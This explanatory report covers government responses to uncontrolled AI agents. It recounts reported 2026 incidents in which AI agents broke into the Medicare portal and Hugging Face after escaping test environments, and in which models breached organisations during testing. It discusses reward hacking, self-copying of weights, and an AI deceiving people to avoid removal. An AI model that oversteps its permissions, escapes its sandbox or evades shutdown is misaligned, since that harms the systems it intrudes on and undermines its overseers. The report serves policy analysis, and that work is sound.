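# How governments respond to threats from autonomous AI systems, and how they choose between diplomacy and force

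## What kinds of AI threat governments face and what they can do

In June 2026 an AI agent from the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, while researching public medical spending, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). No person had told it to break in, so the Australian government faced an intrusion that no spy, criminal gang or foreign army had directed.

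Governments can respond to a threat from an autonomous AI system in ways that range from telephoning the company that runs it to bombing the building that houses its computers. The best response depends mostly on whether anyone can still switch the system off, and whether that person is willing to talk. The terms used in this field are new and people use them loosely, so this section defines them first.

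### AI agents and their limits

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, code that it writes and runs, and other computers. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, describes agents as AI tools that can act on their own and might add to human workers or even replace them. A person sets the task and the software works out the steps, sometimes thousands of them, usually without anyone looking at each one before it happens.

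The agent runs on a trained AI model, which is stored as a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems) can run the model. The developer is the company that trains and operates the system. The host state is the country whose law governs the developer or the data centre. These can be two different countries, since a company under American law may well run its models in a data centre abroad.

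Developers limit their agents with written instructions and with permissions that determine which files and sites an agent may reach. During tests, they also use a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the world. Training can work against all of these limits. In one common method, the developer scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. If the score depends only on the final answer, a forbidden shortcut scores as well as following the rules, and it scores higher when the task can't be done within the rules. The model can therefore learn to break rules to get a high score, which researchers call reward hacking.

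After the Medicare portal refused the agent certain information, the agent chose to "scale the fence", as Australia's deputy prime minister put it in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A human researcher would normally accept the refusal, but an agent trained to find a requested figure may treat it as an obstacle and try again. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", which doesn't establish how far this explanation applies to the Medicare case.

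An uncontrolled agent is an AI agent that acts outside the limits its operator set, without the operator directing it to do so. If a criminal tells an agent to rob a bank and it does, the agent is under control, and the threat comes from the criminal. An operator may still be able to stop an uncontrolled agent within seconds once somebody notices what it is doing.

### The word "rogue"

Newspapers, politicians and many security experts call such agents "rogue". The argument over the word flared up in July 2026, after OpenAI agents being tested for their hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objects in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it".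 The agent cheated, but on this view it was reaching its assigned objective by a route nobody had closed, not rebelling.

Ahmed (2026) makes a political version of this objection in *'Going rogue'*, a column for Fortune. He argues that talk of agents that "escape" is convenient for the companies, because people seem less responsible once the public pictures the software as a person with a will. He borrows the AI researcher Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering" to describe how a system's designer, the firm that deploys it, the business customer and the end user can all blame one another. This makes it hard for a government to decide whom to contact.

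Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" fits the Hugging Face break-in if it means behaviour far outside what the developer intended. He told Scientific American that hacking another company was plainly an unacceptable way to finish the task. That seems right. The agents did what the score rewarded, but this was narrower than what OpenAI wanted from them, a difference Woodward's account misses.

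In *Going rogue*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom accepts that the agents kept the objective their testers gave them, but he still finds "didn't go rogue" deeply misleading because the phrase would also cover the paperclip maximiser. In that thought experiment, an AI given the job of making paperclips causes a catastrophe because it is so good at the job, and it needs no malice to do so.

The two camps largely agree about what happened but disagree about what a reader will conclude from the word. "Uncontrolled" is safer because it describes conduct without making a claim about motive. Woodward and Ahmed have the stronger argument about responsibility, because a developer picked the objective and built the barriers, so someone can be held to account. That doesn't mean the next incident will be small, and Haggstrom's reply on that point is still right.

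### A foreign company's agent that does harm in peacetime

In the mildest kind of AI threat, a company in a friendly country runs an agent that does damage across a border, and nobody in either government wanted it to happen. The Medicare case was of this kind. Information Age reported that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". A more capable agent could do far more harm in a hospital network or a payment system, and the incident would still be of this kind.

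Here a government has someone to negotiate with, usually both the developer and its host state. The developer can stop the agent, knows or can find out what it did, and has customers and a reputation to protect. The host state has legal power over the developer, though it may also want to protect a national champion. A threat of force would be absurd between allies, and it would add little because the company already has reasons to end the incident.

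But such an incident may not look like an accident to its victim. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) remark that the Hugging Face intrusion looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group. A government that mistakes a company's agent for a hostile state's hackers will start by dealing with the wrong party.

### An agent that nobody can stop

Loss of control is a situation in which nobody can reliably stop or correct an AI system, but experts differ on how strictly to define it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026)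 uses a much broader definition, which includes any case where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The Medicare intrusion arguably meets the broader definition but falls far short of the stricter one.

An official who hears "loss of control" may picture either an embarrassing incident at one company or the end of human government. One way to avoid this ambiguity is to treat loss of control as a matter of degree. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) sets out three bands from Apollo Research: deviation, which causes harm below the level of a national emergency; bounded loss of control, which causes severe damage that people can contain only with difficulty; and strict loss of control, which is permanent.

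An AI agent might get beyond anyone's control by copying its own weights to computers its developer doesn't control, so that the developer's off switch stops only the original. A thief could also steal the weights, which is one reason Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, want governments to strengthen the security around them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems among the possible causes of losing control.

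Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes two kinds of loss of control that call for different responses. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, so the response has to escalate as the system adapts. In an accidental one, many systems interact faster than humans can supervise, or a society has become too dependent on AI to switch it off. For accidents caused by fast interactions, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes.

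Governments facing an unstoppable agent may have nobody to negotiate with, because its developer wants to help but can't. They could in principle negotiate with the software itself, but Gruetzemacher expects that even a contained system might use deception or persuasion to avoid removal, so they would have good reason to distrust any bargain it offered. The remaining option is to cut off the data centres, networks and electricity the system needs, along with the factories and robots it would also need at global scale. Much of this infrastructure will be in other countries, so governments will still have plenty to negotiate with each other.

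No government has yet had to do this. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, as they strictly define it. The break-ins that summer cast some doubt on this judgement but don't refute it, because an agent that has gone outside its limits is still far from being one that nobody can switch off.

### A rival state's AI project

Governments also fear AI systems that have done nothing yet. A rival state, or a company it backs, may be building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most mental work, though definitions vary. Beyond that lies superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work. (Since 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general, which muddies things.)

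Other countries may fear that such a project will succeed and give a rival a lasting military and economic lead, or that it will fail to keep the system under control and everyone will suffer. The journalists Sanger and Volz found both fears in Washington in September 2026. President Trump, asked about human extinction, said he had no concerns about it and worried instead about what would happen "if we don't win AI". Computer scientists and some officials worried about agents that nobody could control.

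In either case, the worried government would negotiate with its rival, but they would discuss different things. If it fears that the rival's AI system will escape control, the rival also has much to lose, and the two sides can discuss safeguards, tests and warnings without either giving up the race. If it fears that the rival will succeed, safeguards don't address the fear, because the government doesn't want its rival to have even a perfectly safe system. It would be satisfied only if the project were slowed, shared or stopped. The rival can't easily tell which fear is behind a request to pause, because a request made for safety sounds much like an attempt to catch up.

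Cases can also change from one kind to another. A company's agent that copies itself abroad may become impossible to stop. If the host state shields the developer from all questions, an accident will look like state policy.

### The range of responses

The mildest response is to contact the developer. For this to work, the government has to know which developer's agent it is dealing with, have a contact who answers at night, and reach a person with authority to halt a running system. The developer must also understand what its own agents are doing. An essay in the defence magazine War on the Rocks notes that unauthorised messages between agents had been visible inside OpenAI since May 2026, but that their significance became clear only after a security alert in July.

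The government can go a step further and request that the developer stop the agent, preserve the records, hand them over and say who else was hit. This works only as far as the developer is willing to comply, which depends on what it stands to lose in reputation or sales. The government must also rely on the developer's honesty. The same essay points out that public institutions investigate after the fact and only as far as the laboratories choose to share their data.

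A state can compel a developer by legal order if it has a law that covers the case and can reach the developer's staff, offices, money or customers. The host state can usually reach all of these. A victim state abroad may be able to reach only the customers, so it can shut the company out of its market but can't send an inspector to the data centre. The host state's law may also be weak. Sanger and Volz report that the American review of new models in 2026 was voluntary and didn't apply to open-source models.

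When the developer is out of reach or the project belongs to a state, governments have to talk to each other. They need a channel set up before the crisis and an official on the other side who can actually give orders to the developer or the project. Agreements to restrain a project also need a way to check that the other side is complying. An agent that spreads in hours will spread faster than governments can negotiate, unless the two sides have agreed in advance what each will do. Gruetzemacher thinks states can respond to an unstoppable agent with copies in several countries only by coordinating or by acting on another state's territory without its consent.

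Covert sabotage is the first response that involves breaking into someone else's systems. A state secretly damages a project, for instance by corrupting the data or code that goes into a model, or by making expensive chips fail. To do this, the state needs spies or hackers with access, good knowledge of the target, and a fair chance that nobody will prove who did it. Some strategists expect the threat of sabotage to keep rival states from racing for dominance, an idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

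In an open cyberattack, a government shuts down the network or power controls of a rival's data centre without hiding its role, perhaps because it wants the rival to know. The government needs a way into the target, which usually takes long preparation, and must be prepared for retaliation in kind. The effect may not last, because engineers can restore systems from backups. The damage is also hard to confine, because power and networks serve hospitals and households too.

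The most forceful option is a kinetic attack, which uses weapons to destroy a data centre or its power supply. The strike is preventive if it is meant to stop a future shift in power, and preemptive if it responds to an attack that the striking state believes is imminent. The attacker needs to know where the compute is, have weapons that can reach it, and be ready for war with the state whose territory it hits. It also has to find every copy of the weights, because a copy on another continent would survive the strike, and anyone there with enough compute could start the model again.

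The responses are listed from least to most force, which is a poor guide to which works best. Calling a developer who can end the run in a minute is more effective than a missile strike. Governments can also skip steps or take several at once, and they can protect themselves at home by disconnecting their own systems, which needs nobody's permission. Mistakes become steadily more serious as the force increases. An official who calls the wrong company can easily correct the error, but a government that bombs the wrong data centre has attacked a country that did nothing to it.

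## Earlier cases: self-spreading software, autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Governments had to deal with machines acting without a human decision long before the break-ins of 2026. The closest precedent is a program from 1988 that kept spreading after its author wanted it to stop. By contrast, governments have tried to agree on rules for autonomous weapons and computers in nuclear command before a disaster happens.

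### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that runs by itself and copies itself from one machine to the next. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, wrote one to show how poor security was on the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. According to the appeal ruling in his case, *United States v. Morris* (Second Circuit, 1991), he released it on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide that it came from Cornell.

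The worm contained no AI and followed fixed rules. It got into machines by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using a feature that let one computer accept connections from another without a password. Then it collected the addresses of other machines and tried to break into them.

Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed, so he had it check whether a machine already held a copy. But he worried that administrators would set their machines to report a copy falsely, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He had badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine, and they accumulated until computers slowed severely or crashed.

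When Morris saw this, he called a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 the next morning with instructions for stopping the worm. *The Internet Worm Incident*, by the Purdue University computer scientist Spafford (1991), reports that the warning took well over 24 hours to get through because the worm had clogged the machines that should have carried it. The code also had no mechanism to halt the spread, the paper notes, so Morris could not stop the worm even though he wanted to help.

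The people who stopped the worm were mostly university programmers. By 5 a.m. on 3 November, a group at Berkeley had worked out initial steps to halt it, and that evening the group published fixes for both flawed programs. Congress's audit office, GAO (1989), reported that most sites were clean by the evening of 4 November and that government staff had played only a small part. The Defense Communications Agency did cut the mail links between the research network and the unclassified military network for about a day.

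The responders had more trouble reaching each other than understanding the worm. Users didn't know whom to tell. Spafford's machines were so overloaded that he couldn't read the email warning him about it. Many sites disconnected from the network, which protected them but also cut them off from the repairs. Any government that responds to a spreading AI agent by disconnecting its networks will face the same problem, unless it has some other way to receive instructions.

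The usual estimate of 6,000 infected computers is weak. GAO traced it to press accounts that reportedly took an estimate that 10 percent of MIT's machines were infected and applied it to the whole Internet, although the proportion of vulnerable machines varied between sites. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the total at 1,000 to 3,000, and Spafford's estimate of "less than 5%" of machines also implies fewer than 3,000. No one was responsible for counting infections, but the lower range seems more believable to me than 6,000.

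The worm's lasting result was the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, announced in December. According to Claims Journal (2015), a DARPA official ran into the head of a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University twelve days after the worm appeared, and the two agreed to start a response team there. Spafford instead says that a separate break-in on 29 November led DARPA to set up the team. Both accounts can be partly right if the break-in sped up an existing plan, and in either case the team was running within about six weeks of the worm's appearance.

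CERT began as a five-person coordination centre with more than 100 specialists on call. It had no authority beyond making recommendations. Spafford complained that it served just two of the Internet's many networks and might end up competing with similar teams elsewhere. Such teams did multiply, but in 1990 they formed a global forum, FIRST, to share information. The computing magazine Communications of the ACM later reported 313 member teams in 68 countries. William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists who proposed the original team, told the magazine that nobody would have trusted a single team enough.

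The courts took longer to respond. Prosecutors could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, but GAO warned that it was untested in such cases and did not define "access". It was unclear, for instance, whether a program that arrived by email, a route nominally open to it, had gained access without authorization. A jury still convicted Morris, and in May 1990 the trial court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

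On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause the damage. The Second Circuit held that he had to intend the unauthorised access but not the resulting damage. It also held that his access was unauthorised because he had used the mail program as a way in rather than to send mail. This reasoning fits an uncontrolled AI agent poorly. Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, but a developer whose agent breaks in against instructions can deny intending either the entry or the damage.

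### Rules for autonomous weapons

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A remotely piloted drone isn't autonomous if the pilot selects the target and decides to attack, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

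The United States wrote rules for its own forces before international talks began. The Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but it doesn't ban the weapons. The updated *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) keeps that wording and requires rigorous testing of hardware and software under realistic conditions. An official called the new version "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

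Neither version explains what level of judgment is appropriate, an omission that the Arms Control Association and Human Rights Watch (2023) both criticise. Flexible wording has some merit, since a gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire within seconds and a drone that hunts vehicles doesn't. But officials can also use such wording to approve nearly anything. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

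The more important gap for AI agents is that the department's original 2012 text excluded autonomous systems for cyber operations, so it did not cover software that breaks into computers by itself.

The department can also change its policy. In April 2026 it approved, without announcing it, a revised targeting doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The doctrine also states that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine looks ahead, but an assurance about present practice does little to commit a military to keeping it.

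*El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language story in Formosa Deportiva, mentions a presidential memorandum from June that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. By December the department was setting deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

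International talks on autonomous weapons have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members agreed to the talks in 2013 and held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. A formal group of government experts followed, and in 2023 the members gave it three years to draft, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement.

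According to the peace organisation WILPF, the number of states ready to move on to negotiations on the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. In September the experts adopted their report by consensus, leaving open whether an agreement would be legally binding.

That question dominated the review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Reuters reporting in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. According to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Ukraine, which is fighting a war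 with heavy drone use, was among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol.

Supporters of a treaty argue that commanders can't follow the rules protecting civilians if they can't predict what their weapons will attack. The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable systems and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Opponents can answer that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. That is true, but the law doesn't settle how much control a human must keep, and neither does the American directive.

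The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Russia's objections over procedure forced delegates to cancel several formal meetings, and delegates argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on 21 November. They finally gave the experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. One diplomat from a country that wants new law found the outcome disappointing but thought it could have been much worse.

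Some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Willing states could then write strict rules without a Russian or American veto, but those rules might bind only countries that don't build many of these weapons.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The fear in nuclear command is that software will misread a warning or act on it before a person can step in. In a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons.

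China accepted part of this position on 16 November 2024, when President Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima. They agreed on the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024) account. China's own summary included the same point, Reuters reported in Dawn. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House transcript, 2024).

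The Lima sentence is narrower than the three-country promise of 2022. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. Suppose an AI system reads the radar data, reports that an attack is under way and recommends a response, and a president has six minutes to approve it. Approval would satisfy the Lima sentence because a human made the decision, even though the president had no time to check the system's work. The 2022 promise also covers the step of informing the decision, but neither text defines "control".

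Neither commitment included a way to verify it. Inspectors would have to examine the software inside a rival's nuclear command system, which any state would be extremely reluctant to allow. Still, leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war, so the commitments may well hold without inspection. In September 2026, the United States and China also announced a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, which addresses a different danger.

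### Why some responses came faster than others

The evidence that arms talks take more than a decade is stronger than the evidence that technical coordination takes weeks or that political statements come easily because nobody can verify them. Twelve years after the first expert meeting, there is still no binding rule, and the states involved have only agreed to keep working until 2028.

Technical coordination through CERT started within weeks of the worm, but at first CERT was only a contact point and a list of experts, all in one country and funded by one agency. More than a month after the attack, some software vendors still hadn't supplied repairs. Seven months after it, GAO was still asking for a body to set security policy across the Internet.

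The nuclear statement was a single sentence, but it may have taken a good deal of diplomacy, though this is hard to know. The White House described it as building on an earlier dialogue about AI, and China had not said such a thing before. The statement clearly lacks verification.

The sacrifice each response required of governments explains more of the difference than whether engineers or diplomats were in charge. CERT required almost no sacrifice from its users and helped all of them. In the nuclear statement, two leaders agreed to keep a power neither wanted to lose. An agreement in Geneva would require militaries to give up weapons they expect to need, possibly while their enemies keep them. By this reasoning, governments should find it fairly easy to agree on whom to call about an uncontrolled AI agent, and much harder to agree on limits to the agents they want for themselves.

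Such limits would also be hard to check. In 1988 an administrator could inspect a machine to see whether the worm was gone, but an outside observer of a drone strike usually can't tell whether a person chose the target. A News notes that public information often doesn't establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

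## How governments learned of the 2026 intrusions by AI agents

When AI agents broke into government systems in 2026, the governments mostly learned of it from the companies that ran the agents. In the best-documented case, the government found out twelve weeks later. Until then it couldn't call the developer, demand records or fix the security hole, because it didn't know about the intrusion.

### The attack on Hugging Face

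OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found out almost by accident. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials, the keys its software used to log in, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

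OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Eight days later, it was still working with outside advisers, such as the security firm CrowdStrike, to check what its models had done in its own network and at Hugging Face and other third parties. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, traces the attack mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards during tests of its hacking skills.

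OpenAI could have known sooner. Its longer technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). No government had inspectors inside OpenAI who might have seen those signs and asked about them.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis on the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis is good evidence about that week,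 but it does not cover the rest of the summer, including the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal in June.

### The Medicare portal

After a government site blocked its request for some data in mid-June, the agent in the Medicare case got into an old portal run by Services Australia, the country's social services agency, and copied unpublished health statistics and internal files, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The statistics were aggregated, and the government believes the agent reached no personal data.

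OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing what its models had done during training. It told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a general address that outside researchers use to report security flaws. Officials checked that inbox once a day. Several more days passed before the message reached the national cyber security centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that draws on the BBC. A minister then received a briefing, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese heard later. The delay may explain why some accounts say the government learned of the intrusion only in mid-September.

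Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, may have had an earlier chance to find out. He met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. HeadTopics reposts other outlets' news, so the detail is somewhat uncertain. If it is right, OpenAI had known about the intrusion for about three weeks by then, though Altman himself may not have known.

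Albanese made the case public on 24 September and later told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern". Altman acknowledged problems with OpenAI's protocols. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, said that companies should report incidents promptly, completely and to the right address, and that OpenAI had failed to do so, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

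By September, OpenAI's agents had entered at least four Australian government systems, including Medicare and a research database at the New South Wales crime statistics office. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October that the company had alerted the state government to the database intrusion within 48 hours. He credited a new system that monitors models in real time and raises an alarm when they use the internet in unexpected ways. This is the company's own account of a single case, but it suggests that much of the Medicare delay was avoidable.

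### Anthropic's breaches and the American government sites

On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during faulty tests dating back to April. One of the models had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September the company disclosed a fourth incident.

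Anthropic also looked for intrusions it didn't yet know about. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar case on an Australian site. Australia had to take this on trust, because the records belong to Anthropic and a government could check them only with the company's consent or under a law that gave it access.

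In the United States, OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had probed government websites over the summer. The Associated Press reported this in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Probing a site means testing it for a way in, which is less serious than copying files from it. But it produces the same kind of traffic that comes before an ordinary attack, so officials defending the site can't easily tell whether an intruder will stop there.

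### How long each notice took

The table gives the known dates, all in 2026. A dash means there is no firm date or finder to report. The day counts for Medicare run from the intrusion on 18 June.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected government heard | When the public heard | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI agents) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Not applicable: the victim was a company | 16 July (break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
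| Medicare portal (OpenAI agent) | 18 June | 11 August (day 54) | 10 September (day 84) | 24 September (day 98) | OpenAI, in a review of models in training |
| New South Wales crime statistics (OpenAI agent) | — | — | Within 48 hours, according to OpenAI | By October | OpenAI, through live monitoring |
| Three organisations (Anthropic models) | From April | — | — | 30 July | — |
| US government sites (OpenAI agents) | Summer | — | — | By 25 September | — |

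OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done for the first 54 days of the Medicare delay, then knew for 30 days without telling Australia. A duty to report promptly would have shortened only those 30 days. Shortening the first 54 would have required OpenAI to watch its agents more closely or Services Australia to notice the intruder in its own portal. The Australian government could also have reduced the delay by passing the email between its offices faster.

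OpenAI published its findings about the Hugging Face intrusion on 26 August, halfway through those 30 days. By then it had staff and outside advisers working on that intrusion, while the Australian government had heard nothing about the one at Medicare. OpenAI didn't need a complete account of the Medicare intrusion to tell Services Australia which portal to close, though it could plausibly say that it needed time to establish what had happened.

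An early warning would have let Australia close the portal, save its access records before they were overwritten, check whether the same agents had visited other agencies, and ask OpenAI what else the agents had done. Delay makes these steps less useful. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly found flaw and now take about ten hours. Such averages depend heavily on which flaws are counted, but if his figure is even roughly right, a criminal had ample time to find the flaw the agents had used.

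Australia was fortunate that the agent had copied only aggregate statistics, and Albanese called the incident minor. The delay would have been much more dangerous if the agent had entered a hospital's systems or left behind software that kept running.

### What the law already requires

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from 2025 agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

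California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

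If these deadlines had applied to Medicare and run from 11 August, the New York rule would have required a report by 14 August, the European code by 16 August and the California law by 26 August. Even the earliest deadline would have fallen 57 days after the intrusion.

But the laws probably don't cover such a case at all. California's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that copies health statistics from an old portal doesn't clearly fit any of these, and the copying would also be hard to describe as serious harm under the European Act. Legislators set these thresholds high to keep regulators from receiving too many trivial reports, so a government can suffer a real intrusion that nobody has to report.

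The reports also don't go directly to the government of a foreign victim. OpenAI could file a perfect report with California or the EU without the Australian government hearing of it, unless the officials who received it passed it on. A victim state can avoid depending on those officials by requiring every developer that does business on its territory to report to it, as Australia now proposes.

### Voluntary sharing in the United States

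The United States relies heavily on companies to share information voluntarily. In November 2026, a federal task force discussed reporting by developers and infrastructure firms. The main existing law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, gives companies privacy and liability protections when they share information about cyber threats and software flaws with the government or each other, but does not require them to share it.

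The cyber information sharing law lapsed briefly during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress then passed a short extension to 30 September, and a stopgap spending bill later moved the expiry date to 11 December. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns.

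In November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep a clause in the annual defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House had passed the clause, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version after a vote to start failed 50 to 46 in July. Industry groups had warned earlier that a lapse would put at risk Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse in which companies and agencies jointly find and repair software flaws. The groups want the legal protection for themselves, but their argument is reasonable, because a company lawyer who isn't sure the law is in force will probably advise waiting.

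The law is poorly suited to uncontrolled agents, even while it is in force. Congress wrote it mainly for companies that want to warn others about an attack by someone else. A developer that reports its own agent admits that its software broke in, and protection for sharing that information doesn't excuse the break-in. The developer therefore has the most reason to keep quiet when only it knows what happened.

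### Australia's 18 recommendations

Albanese's government ordered a rapid review in September and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November. The prime minister's department ran the review with Australia's cyber security coordinator, signals intelligence agency, AI Safety Institute, Office of AI and Services Australia itself. The government accepted every recommendation but released neither the report nor its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check the reasons for the recommendations, including what the reviewers concluded about the government's own inbox.

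Australia's published AI review creates no new reporting duty and sets no starting date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. Recommendation 3 is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents caused by agents. Many headlines nevertheless announced that Australia would force companies to report, and Albanese encouraged this reading when he told journalists that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting".

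The reporting duty would be one of six that the government will consider for AI companies, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in the Guardian. The others are to

- keep safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use,
- identify and manage serious risks,
- allow independent evaluation of models,
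- publish a safety framework, and
- respond when standards and rules change.

The duty to keep controls in place during development matters most for a case like the Medicare intrusion, because the agent was still in training at the time and a law that covered only finished products would not have applied to it.

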